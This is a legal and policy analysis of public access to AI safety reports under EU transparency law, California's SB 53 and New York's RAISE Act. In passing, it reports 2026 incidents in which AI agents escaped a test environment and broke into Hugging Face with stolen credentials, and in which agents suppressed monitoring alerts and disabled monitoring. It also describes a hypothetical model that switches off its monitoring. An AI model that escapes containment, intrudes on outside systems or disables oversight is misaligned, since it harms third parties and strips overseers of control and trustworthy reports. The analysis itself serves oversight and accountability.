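If officials do examine the report, they compare each passage with the exceptions in Article 4 of the access law, which overlap heavily with the interests that Article 78 protects.

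| Passage in Northlight's report | Exception | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trick that defeats the pathogen safeguards | Public security | No | Withheld |
| The method of filtering training data | Commercial interests | Yes | Withheld, if Northlight explains the harm |
| The failure rate of 12 in 100 | Perhaps none | Yes, if the exception is commercial | Probably released |
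| A test result that the AI Office is investigating | Investigations | Yes | Withheld while the investigation lasts |
| Names of junior testers | Privacy | No | Withheld |

The Commission has the most freedom when it withholds information on public security grounds. The Court of Justice has recognised that an institution has "wide discretion" to decide whether release would harm this kind of public interest, in a judgment reproduced in a case-law summary by Statewatch, a civil-liberties group. A judge is unlikely to overrule an official who thinks that a jailbreak would help a terrorist. The Commission could also argue that attackers could use the failure rate to choose which model to try, though the number is of little use to them without the jailbreak itself.

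The journalist can overcome the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations by showing an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the test is demanding. In *Batchelor v Commission*, a lawyer who had represented ByteDance, TikTok's owner, asked for internal papers on the Commission's decision to regulate ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the power of the largest platforms. He argued that the public needed to understand how officials were applying a new law. The General Court (2026) agreed that transparency is a public interest but found his arguments too general. An applicant has to show how releasing the specific document would serve that interest, and openness carries less weight in an administrative procedure than in lawmaking.

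The journalist could point to an advertisement in which Northlight promises that its safeguards work. That argument is specific, but the best evidence that the promise is false is in the report she cannot read. She may also have to persuade the Commission that her interest is a public one. In the X dispute, the Commission classed an interest in checking whether a platform obeys the law as private, like that of a defendant who wants evidence for a trial. The Ombudsman disagreed, because dangerous failures on a large platform can harm society as a whole, and people need to know about the risks to decide whether to use it. The Ombudsman's reasoning applies at least as well to a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

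If an exception covers only some passages, the Commission must release the rest. It cannot show a trustworthy applicant the trick in confidence, because anything it releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone. The most she can realistically expect is a heavily redacted report that includes the failure rate.

### The presumption that nobody needs to read it

The Commission may refuse a request without examining the report. EU courts have allowed institutions to presume that releasing documents in certain classes of file would do harm. An applicant can still show that the document she wants falls outside the class or that an overriding public interest justifies release, but she has to do so without having seen the document.

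The Court of Justice accepted a general presumption for State aid files in 2010, in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*. It later did the same for merger files in *Agrofert*, cartel files in *EnBW*, and the early stages of cases against member states in *LPN*. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that in such cases the rules for each procedure bound the Commission to confidentiality and gave outsiders no right to see the file, so opening it through the access law would have undone those rules. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, described the Court as "very understanding" of the Commission's wish to keep such documents from the public.

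In December 2024 the Commission set out the presumptions in a list. The list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act "and comparable administrative procedures". It does not name the AI Act, but the last phrase could cover it. Privacy International objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that the Commission cited no court ruling for adding the two digital laws.

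The list cannot take away rights that the access law grants, since the General Court has held that an institution's own rules must comply with that law. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, and ClientEarth, an environmental law group, have challenged the 2024 rules in court. Their cases were still pending when the Ombudsman issued her recommendation in November 2025.

The case for presuming that Model Reports are confidential is stronger than it was for X's risk assessment. The Ombudsman objected to treating that whole assessment as confidential, mainly because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these assessments with sensitive passages removed. The AI Act has no such requirement for Model Reports, and the Code of Practice asks signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Like the competition rules,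 the AI rules also bind the Commission to confidentiality and let a company facing a fine, but not the public, see the Commission's file.

The Commission also argued that release would make platforms reluctant to cooperate. The Ombudsman answered that the law requires them to cooperate and they face fines if they don't. Her answer is weaker for Model Reports, because a developer that feared publication could decline to sign the Code and make the AI Office ask for each piece of evidence. A presumption against disclosure would also spare a small office from searching hundreds of pages for dangerous details, and any passage it missed could not be made secret again once released.

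The Commission's main difficulty is timing. In ruling against PTC, the General Court (2018) observed that every judgment establishing a presumption had concerned documents in the file of ongoing proceedings. It added that courts must apply presumptions strictly, because these are exceptions to the duty to examine each document. Northlight files its Model Report because it is releasing a model, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. The Commission argued in the X dispute that a risk assessment becomes part of its compliance file on arrival. But if arrival were enough, almost anything a supervised company sent could count as part of an investigation.

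The PTC case helps the journalist less than its result suggests. The General Court found no general presumption of confidentiality for clinical study reports, but the Court of Justice upheld the result on the narrower ground that using a presumption is optional for an institution, so the medicines agency did not have to use one. Northlight therefore cannot insist on a presumption if the Commission prefers to read the report, but the judgment does not stop the Commission from using one.

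Medicine dossiers also differ from Model Reports in two ways. The agency had already authorised Translarna when it received the request, whereas no comparable decision ends the AI Office's supervision of a model. And EU lawmakers have decided that companies should publish clinical study reports soon after a medicine is authorised, as the law firm Bristows explains. They have made no such decision about Model Reports.

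Margoni and King read the AI Act as supporting a rebuttable presumption of transparency, rather than confidentiality, for information people need to enforce their rights. But they describe the documentation that goes to regulators as passing through a confidential channel.

A presumption against disclosure would probably hold for a file that the AI Office has opened to investigate a suspected violation. It is much harder to justify for a Model Report that the Office has merely received. No court has decided either point, and in *Batchelor* the General Court left open a similar question about the Digital Markets Act. It upheld the refusal to release the papers because they related to a pending court case, so it did not need to consider the investigations exception or the presumption attached to it.

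Until a court rules, the Commission's past practice is discouraging for requesters. In October 2024, the department that contains the AI Office refused to release Wikipedia's risk assessments, citing commercial interests, although a non-profit foundation runs the site. The correspondence is on the *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024) page of AsktheEU, a website that publishes access requests and the replies. The Commission also refused to release documents about TikTok and the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* describes another complaint, which followed that refusal.

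### Challenging a refusal

If the Commission refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks it to reconsider. The Secretary-General, the Commission's top official, decides on the application with the agreement of the Commission's Legal Service. The Commission again has 15 working days to answer, or 30 in exceptional cases, and silence counts as a refusal.

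Delay at this stage can give the Commission new grounds for refusal. The Commission first refused to release X's risk assessment in November 2023, citing only commercial interests. The journalist appealed the next day, but the Commission did not reply until June 2024. By then it had opened an investigation into X, which it cited as a second reason to refuse.

After a second refusal, the Dublin journalist can complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, and her staff can read the disputed document, but she cannot order the Commission to release it. In the case of X's assessment, her staff read the document, and in November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine it individually, including the passages X had blacked out in the version it published a year earlier. The Commission declined. In May 2026, more than two and a half years after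 the original request, she closed the case with a finding of maladministration. The journalist who made that request still had only the version X had published.

A court judgment binds the Commission, but getting one can take even longer. The Commission refused ClientEarth's request for documents on a pesticide approval in 2021, and the General Court ruled for the group in March 2026 (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026, *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*). Even after the court annuls a refusal, the Commission makes a new decision, which may rest on different reasons. The journalist must also decide quickly whether to sue, because she has only two months and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not pause the deadline.

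An applicant who is refused can apply again once circumstances have changed, for example after an investigation ends. But under the 2024 rules, the Commission treats proceedings as ongoing until nobody can challenge the final decision in court.

### Requests so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone requesting a Model Report, or of an Ombudsman inquiry or court ruling about one. The best-documented request to the AI Office was about how the Code of Practice was written. In December 2025, a researcher asked for lists of participants, their feedback on the drafts and the tasks of the consultancies that helped, according to the correspondence on AsktheEU.

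The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and then missed it. On 10 February it proposed cutting the request to 15 documents. The researcher replied that this limit had no legal basis and asked for a larger set, including nearly a thousand feedback forms. The Commission later sent several batches of attachments. By the researcher's count, the first substantive answer took about 39 working days, even though these documents were far less sensitive than a Model Report.

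The complaints have been about other matters too. In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, prepared a complaint that consultancies working on the Code had conflicts of interest, Euronews (2025) reported. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, in The Brussels Times, reported that by May 2026 the Ombudsman had three open inquiries involving AI, which concerned technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess EU funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* dealt with an earlier case about access to documents, but those documents were about the proposal for the Act.

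Regulation 1049/2001 does not cover files that national authorities hold. If a French regulator obtained part of Northlight's documentation from the AI Office, a request to that regulator would fall under French access law, and Article 78 would still bind the regulator. The French regulator and the Commission could therefore reach different decisions about releasing the same pages.

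## California's SB 53: confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could refuse a Sacramento journalist's request for a report about a model that deceived its developer with little explanation, because SB 53, passed in 2025, exempts such reports from the California Public Records Act whatever they contain. The Dublin journalist could at least use an access law to make the Commission give reasons.

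The table lists the three kinds of documents that the exemption covers, based on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a public database of AI laws.

| | Critical safety incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Employee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Any frontier developer; members of the public may also report | Large frontier developers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
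| State recipient | Cal OES | Cal OES | Attorney General |
| Timing | 15 days after discovery | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No deadline |
| Limit on which staff may read them | None stated | "Specific need to know" | None stated |
| May go on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Exempt from the Public Records Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

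Every frontier developer must report incidents, including a new company with little revenue that has trained a huge model with investors' money. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report still breaks the law, but the law specifies no penalty for it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The act does not make clear whether the developer must also report the incident to Cal OES. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 described the two duties as alternatives, with a general deadline of 15 days and a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats.

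This affects secrecy because the exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". If a developer warned only a city police department, the department would need another ground to refuse a records request, such as the exemption for investigation files. Cal OES might also leave the incident out of its annual report. The more cautious course for a developer is to notify both agencies.

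Developers have more discretion over their summaries of internal-use risk assessments. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying Cal OES in writing. The act gives Cal OES no express power to request the assessment on which a summary is based. A developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter has nothing to summarize, although its published framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must comply with that framework.

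### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

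Only deception of the developer can qualify before anyone has suffered harm. The catastrophic-risk category requires harm that reaches the threshold given earlier. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

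The most surprising gap is theft of model weights. A foreign intelligence service could copy the most capable model in the world, and the company would not have to report it to Cal OES until someone was hurt as a result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report the same theft. SB 53 is also inconsistent, because its whistleblower provisions contain a second definition of a critical safety incident that includes theft leading to property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the act protects, not what companies must report.

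### Two incidents from 2026

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an early test of this definition. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get in.

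Nobody reported a death or an injury, which rules out the categories of weight theft and loss of control. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the behaviors behind a catastrophic risk, but there is no public sign of damage near $1 billion. The remaining category is deception. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing in August that AI agents could now "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels". But the act requires deceptive techniques, and an agent can get around a control without deceiving the people who set it.

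The escape happened during a test, but that probably does not by itself rule out a duty to report it. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking ability normally has another purpose. So the state could have argued that a report was due, but the argument would have been weak. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considered this a mistake.

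The other episode is a better fit. According to the Attorney General's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in ordinary use and acted against the developer's own monitoring. An agent that suppresses an alert so that its overseers see nothing wrong is arguably deceiving them. It is harder to tell whether the behavior demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because that depends on what the agents were doing while nobody could see them.

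If it did, OpenAI had to file a report with Cal OES within 15 days of the discovery. Outsiders cannot readily check whether it filed one, because Cal OES can refuse to release the report and the act does not require the agency to confirm that one exists.

In both cases, the public learned of the event because OpenAI chose to announce it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can demand the documents behind an SB 53 report, which itself need contain only four facts.

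California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16, which publicized allegations that SB 53 would let the state keep confidential. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to Boone, the suit accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and making deceptive safety promises, and seeks a court order requiring it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

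### Who may read the reports

Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, contains the rules on access. The need-to-know limit covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". It is in the subdivision on internal-use summaries, so the natural reading is that it protects only those summaries.

A developer could try to stretch the stricter protection for reports "related to internal use" to cover some incident reports. Every incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If it was, the report literally fits that wording, and the developer could insist that only a few officials may open it. A report about agents disabling monitoring inside the company would then get the stricter protection, while a report about a model used by customers would not. The legislature had no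 obvious reason to want that difference.

Either Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The sender must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but may send the report anyway. The act does not require the sender to warn the developer first or to get a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

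The exemption allows Cal OES to refuse records requests for incident reports but doesn't require it to. The act says the office "may" share the reports with legislators and the governor, so it could share nothing with legislators and still comply. CalMatters (2025) therefore overstates both points when it says that the public cannot get the reports through records requests and that they will go to legislators and the governor instead, perhaps with redactions.

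The list of reports that officials may pass on does not include internal-use summaries. Suppose Northlight, the hypothetical developer, tells Cal OES in a summary in March that a model its engineers use every day might learn to switch off its monitoring. In July the model does so, and Northlight reports an incident. Cal OES may send the July report to the Legislature, but it has no express permission to send the March summary, and the need-to-know rule weighs against doing so. Legislators could then learn of the incident without learning that Northlight had warned Cal OES of the danger four months earlier.

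California's exemption does not protect copies of the reports held by federal agencies, because a state statute cannot control requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold its copy, a federal agency would have to rely on a federal exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

### What the text does not forbid

SB 53 does not prohibit Cal OES from publishing an incident report and sets no penalty for an official who does. It also does not stop a developer from publishing its own report or giving it to a journalist.

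Northlight's lawyers would have one decent argument against an agency that wanted to publish an incident report. The legislature named four recipients for these reports, and the public is not among them, so a court might infer that officials may not send them to anyone else. That would be a problem for safety, because other AI developers are not on the list either, and they would need a warning about any weakness their models share. But even a court that accepted the inference could distinguish between passing on a company's report and describing the danger in the agency's own words. A short public warning that named no company would probably be lawful under either reading.

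On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries "confidentially". The act uses that word only for the summaries. A web page cannot create a statutory duty of secrecy, but a company that relied on the invitation would have good reason to complain if its incident report later appeared online.

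In the finding quoted earlier, the legislature justified the exemption on grounds of public safety and incident response. It did not mention trade secrets or a need to encourage frank reporting. If either was a real reason, the legislature left it out of the explanation that the state constitution required. The exemption also applies equally to every file, so a three-line report that a model disabled a log, and that its developer has since fixed the fault, is as exempt as a report that explains how to repeat an attack.

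The same act opens with findings that favor openness. In one, the legislature calls whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" key instruments of transparency. In another, it says reporting should give both the government and the public timely and accurate information. The finding on incident reports is narrower and concerns keeping public authorities promptly informed. The legislature seems to have meant the published frameworks and transparency reports for the public, and the incident reports for officials.

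### From the Attorney General to the disaster agency

An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General run incident reporting and allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, after amendments that Senator Scott Wiener announced that month. By September, the bill gave incident reporting to Cal OES and had the Department of Technology only advise on definitions.

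Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The enacted version did, however, broaden the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50.

It is less clear whether changing the recipient weakened the law. Cal OES coordinates emergency response, and a company may speak more freely about a misbehaving model to emergency officials than to the state's chief prosecutor. The office can also act on a report quickly, which is more useful than a lawsuit in the first days of an incident.

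But the change divided the evidence between two offices. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing report, yet the Attorney General does not automatically receive the reports. If a Northlight employee tells the Attorney General that the company concealed an incident, the Attorney General must ask Cal OES whether Northlight filed anything. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Attorney General, whose department presumably counts as an appropriate state agency, but the act does not require it to do so or require the two offices to compare their files.

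### The employee channel

The company writes the other two kinds of report, so an employee's report is the state's best check on them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. If the employee later sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

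A weakness of SB 53's whistleblower rules is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition covers safety staff but may not cover an engineer who notices gaps in a monitoring log, or a publicist who is told to call a serious failure minor. It also does not mention outside contractors, even though developers use outside evaluators for some of the testing that reveals such problems. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, still applies to other employees, but the rules written for this industry do not.

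SB 53's special protection for employee disclosures does not cover disclosures to Cal OES. An employee who knows that Northlight's incident report is false would naturally want to tell Cal OES, which received the report and accepts reports from the public through its portal. But the special protection does cover disclosures to the Attorney General, so it is safer to tell that office, even though it does not have the incident report.

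Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the disclosure. The Attorney General has no matching duty to reply, so an employee could hear more about a complaint from the accused company than from the state.

The act also protects employees' identities unevenly. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality when publishing figures on employee reports, but when officials pass an individual report to the Legislature or a federal agency, the risks they must strongly consider do not include risks to the employee. Safety teams can be small, so a description of what somebody saw may be enough to identify them. A careful office would remove such details before sharing the report.

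### Does secrecy make reporters more candid?

People who defend confidential reporting usually point to aviation. Bommasani and colleagues cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a successful NASA program to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily send tens of thousands of reports a year, many about their own mistakes.

Confidentiality is only part of the reason pilots report their errors. The US aviation regulator generally does not punish a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports to NASA within ten days. Pilots who report get both confidentiality and leniency, so the number of reports is not enough to tell how much each encourages reporting. SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but not leniency. A developer's incident report may reach the Attorney General and may reveal that the company violated its own safety framework, which is grounds for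 a penalty. Congress dealt with this problem more directly in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which exempts companies' reports from public-records requests and restricts regulators from using them as the basis for enforcement.

Aviation's example favors more openness than SB 53, which exempts the whole report from public disclosure. NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports and publishes many of them in a searchable public database. This protects the people who report while letting every pilot read what went wrong.

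The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether companies will disclose problems only in private. OpenAI announced the July Hugging Face incident without any promise of secrecy and, according to its spokesman, later published detailed technical and independent reports. But that incident was unusually hard to hide, since the victim was another company that could have disclosed it. OpenAI's public disclosure about disabled monitoring is stronger evidence that companies will speak openly, because outsiders need not have found out.

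The Attorney General's later complaint may discourage other developers from making similar disclosures, because it cites OpenAI's own disclosure about monitoring among its allegations. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably advise making the next such announcement shorter. An exemption from records requests would do little to change that advice, since the lawyer would be worried about legal action by the state rather than requests from journalists.

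The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is strongest for employees, who risk their jobs and most closely resemble the pilots. It is weaker for developers, who must report anyway. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Confidentiality might lead a company to write more than the short statement the act requires, but the act doesn't reward the extra detail.

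### The annual report

The public gets a yearly summary instead of the incident reports themselves. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing.

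Cal OES sends its report to the Legislature and the Governor. The act does not expressly require it to post the report online, but the exemption from the Public Records Act does not cover the report, so anyone should be able to request a copy. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Neither report will cover the internal-use summaries, and the public may never learn how many companies have filed a summary.

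Leaving out a company's name protects its identity only when the report could plausibly describe many companies. A health department can publish the number of hospital infections in a state with hundreds of hospitals without revealing where they occurred, but only a handful of companies train models above the 10^26 threshold. If Cal OES reported that in 2026 it reviewed one incident, in which agents deceived their developer during internal use, many readers would immediately think of OpenAI's October disclosure. If the incident had actually happened at a different company, the anonymous report would have damaged OpenAI's reputation for that company's failure.

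Cal OES could avoid this by leaving out the type of incident, whether it involved internal use, and the month, but its report would then give only a count of one incident. The problem hardly arises for three of the four kinds of incident, because a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage would probably be in the news already. Anonymity therefore matters most for deception, which outsiders are least likely to have noticed and about which a bare count reveals least.

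Cal OES could publish some useful figures without identifying anyone, such as the average time between an incident's discovery and its report, the share of reports that missed the deadline, the number it passed to the Legislature, and the number that came from members of the public. The act neither requires nor prevents the publication of these figures.

The first report may also make 2026 look safer than it was. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Developers had to report these incidents only if they hurt somebody, did catastrophic damage or involved deception of the developer. The summary for 2026 could therefore lawfully show no critical safety incidents, even though the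 governor regards the year as alarming.

### Proposals to change the rules

OpenAI was among those who asked for a stronger law, saying in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

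On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published advice on carrying out the existing law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), co-written with Scott Singer and about a dozen others, treats the triage of incident information, meaning deciding which reports need attention first, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, so the advice has a fair chance of reaching the people who need it.

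The act already contains a crude form of triage. Cal OES "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. This is sensible for a portal that anyone can use, since trivial complaints could otherwise take up much of the office's time. But if an outside researcher reports an incident that the developer has not yet discovered, or has decided not to report, the state has no duty to review it. A better rule would sort reports first by their evidence and then by who sent them.

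Cal OES would find it harder to get more information through implementation alone. It can design a form with extra questions, but the act requires an incident report to include only four things. A developer that provided those four and left the extra questions blank would have a good argument that it had complied.

The state's own proposals came eight days later. Governor Newsom had ordered a review in September, and the Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. It recommends mandatory baseline standards, independent testing, a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. As of December 2026, the law is still SB 53 as enacted.

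The Governor's Office summarizes the recommendation as an expansion of safety incident reporting. According to Newsweek, developers would have to report most incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and "imminent catastrophic risks" would keep a 24-hour limit. The current 24-hour rule applies when an incident puts even one person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the bill kept the statutory meaning of "catastrophic," which is harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the 24-hour deadline would cover fewer emergencies than it does now.

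A 48-hour deadline would also make reports less detailed. Two days after a model escapes, its developer may know little more than that it reached the internet. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports when they learn more but does not require this, so a shorter first deadline would increase the state's need for a compulsory second report.

Faster reporting also does not help with events that fall outside the act's definition of an incident. If the legislature changed only the number of days, OpenAI would probably still have had nothing to report in July. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers, but not to the definition of an incident. The legislature itself would have to rewrite that definition.

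None of the three headline recommendations in the Governor's summary would change the exemption from the Public Records Act. If the state widened the definition to include escapes but kept the exemption, Cal OES would receive many more reports and the public would still see only the yearly summary. With more incidents to cover, though, the summary could include more detail without identifying anyone. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

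## New York's RAISE Act: a different agency and different limits

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident. But developers will report to a financial regulator, which can share more of the files than California's disaster agency and may also be able to demand more from them. The New York State Senate's online code gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date.

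### The version New York passed first

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature, required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The developer had to publish the protocol with "appropriate redactions", which could cover trade secrets. If the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division asked, the developer had to show them the protocol, redacting only what federal law required.

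Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, although the bill gave officials no express right to see those records. An earlier draft would have added outside audits, but the legislature dropped them before it passed the bill. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes annual audit reports to the Attorney General, with redacted copies for the public.

The 2025 version contained no public-records exemption. To refuse a journalist's request for an incident report, the agency would have had to rely on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Law, the state's general law on access to government records.

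Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments it had agreed on with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her approval memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She also promised in the memorandum to create a new office to receive the reports, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

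Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original, introduced the replacement in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, repealed and replaced the earlier text. Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of that year's laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the agreed changes narrow the differences from California's law but don't remove all of them.

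The 2025 version of the act let officials read a developer's full protocol on request. The current act replaces the protocol with a frontier AI framework. Developers must still keep an unredacted copy for five years, but the act does not expressly entitle any official to see it. It does require developers to give the state quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, which the 2025 version did not.

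Developers will also have to report fewer incidents to the state. The 2025 version covered the theft of model weights and the critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face would probably have qualified under that version, but probably would not under the definition New York took from California.

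### Who receives the reports

Developers will file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers, and Davis Wright Tremaine says it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. It is used to holding companies' sensitive records but is less familiar with deciding whether a model has deceived its developer.

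DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). That employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. The office can grow without relying on the state budget because the act charges its running costs to the large frontier developers.

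Those developers must register by January 1, and DIGIT has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Each files a disclosure statement with its business names, offices, contacts and some of its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

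DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, which SB 53 does not require. The public will be able to see which companies must assess and report on internal use, but not whether they have sent a summary. The act's records exemption does not mention the disclosure statements, so if a journalist requested the ownership details in them, DIGIT would need another ground to refuse.

The Attorney General enforces most of the act. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit to lead that work under Cristy Phillips (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation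 and up to $3 million for each later one, a tenth of what the 2025 version allowed. DIGIT's own penalties cover only registration and unpaid charges.

So in New York, as in California, one office reads the reports and another punishes companies that fail to file them. New York's act does a little more to connect the two offices, because DIGIT "shall consider" sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, though it can decide not to.

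Employee tips have less protection in New York than in California. According to Spangler, James's office issued an alert in September about a whistleblower portal for technology workers. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, and its exemption for incident reports covers reports submitted to DIGIT. If a Northlight engineer used the portal to report that the company had hidden an incident, the Attorney General would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions to withhold the tip. The exception for law enforcement records would probably be enough during an investigation, but might not be afterwards.

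### How the reporting rules differ from California's

Section 1422 of the amended act, which the New York State Senate publishes, contains most of the rules on reporting and access.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |
| Changing the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer notifies the state | DIGIT must agree |
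| Staff who may read reports on internal use | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Who else may receive incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| Passing on internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Weighing trade secrets and security before sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | DIGIT "may consider" them |
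| First annual report | 2027 | 2028 |

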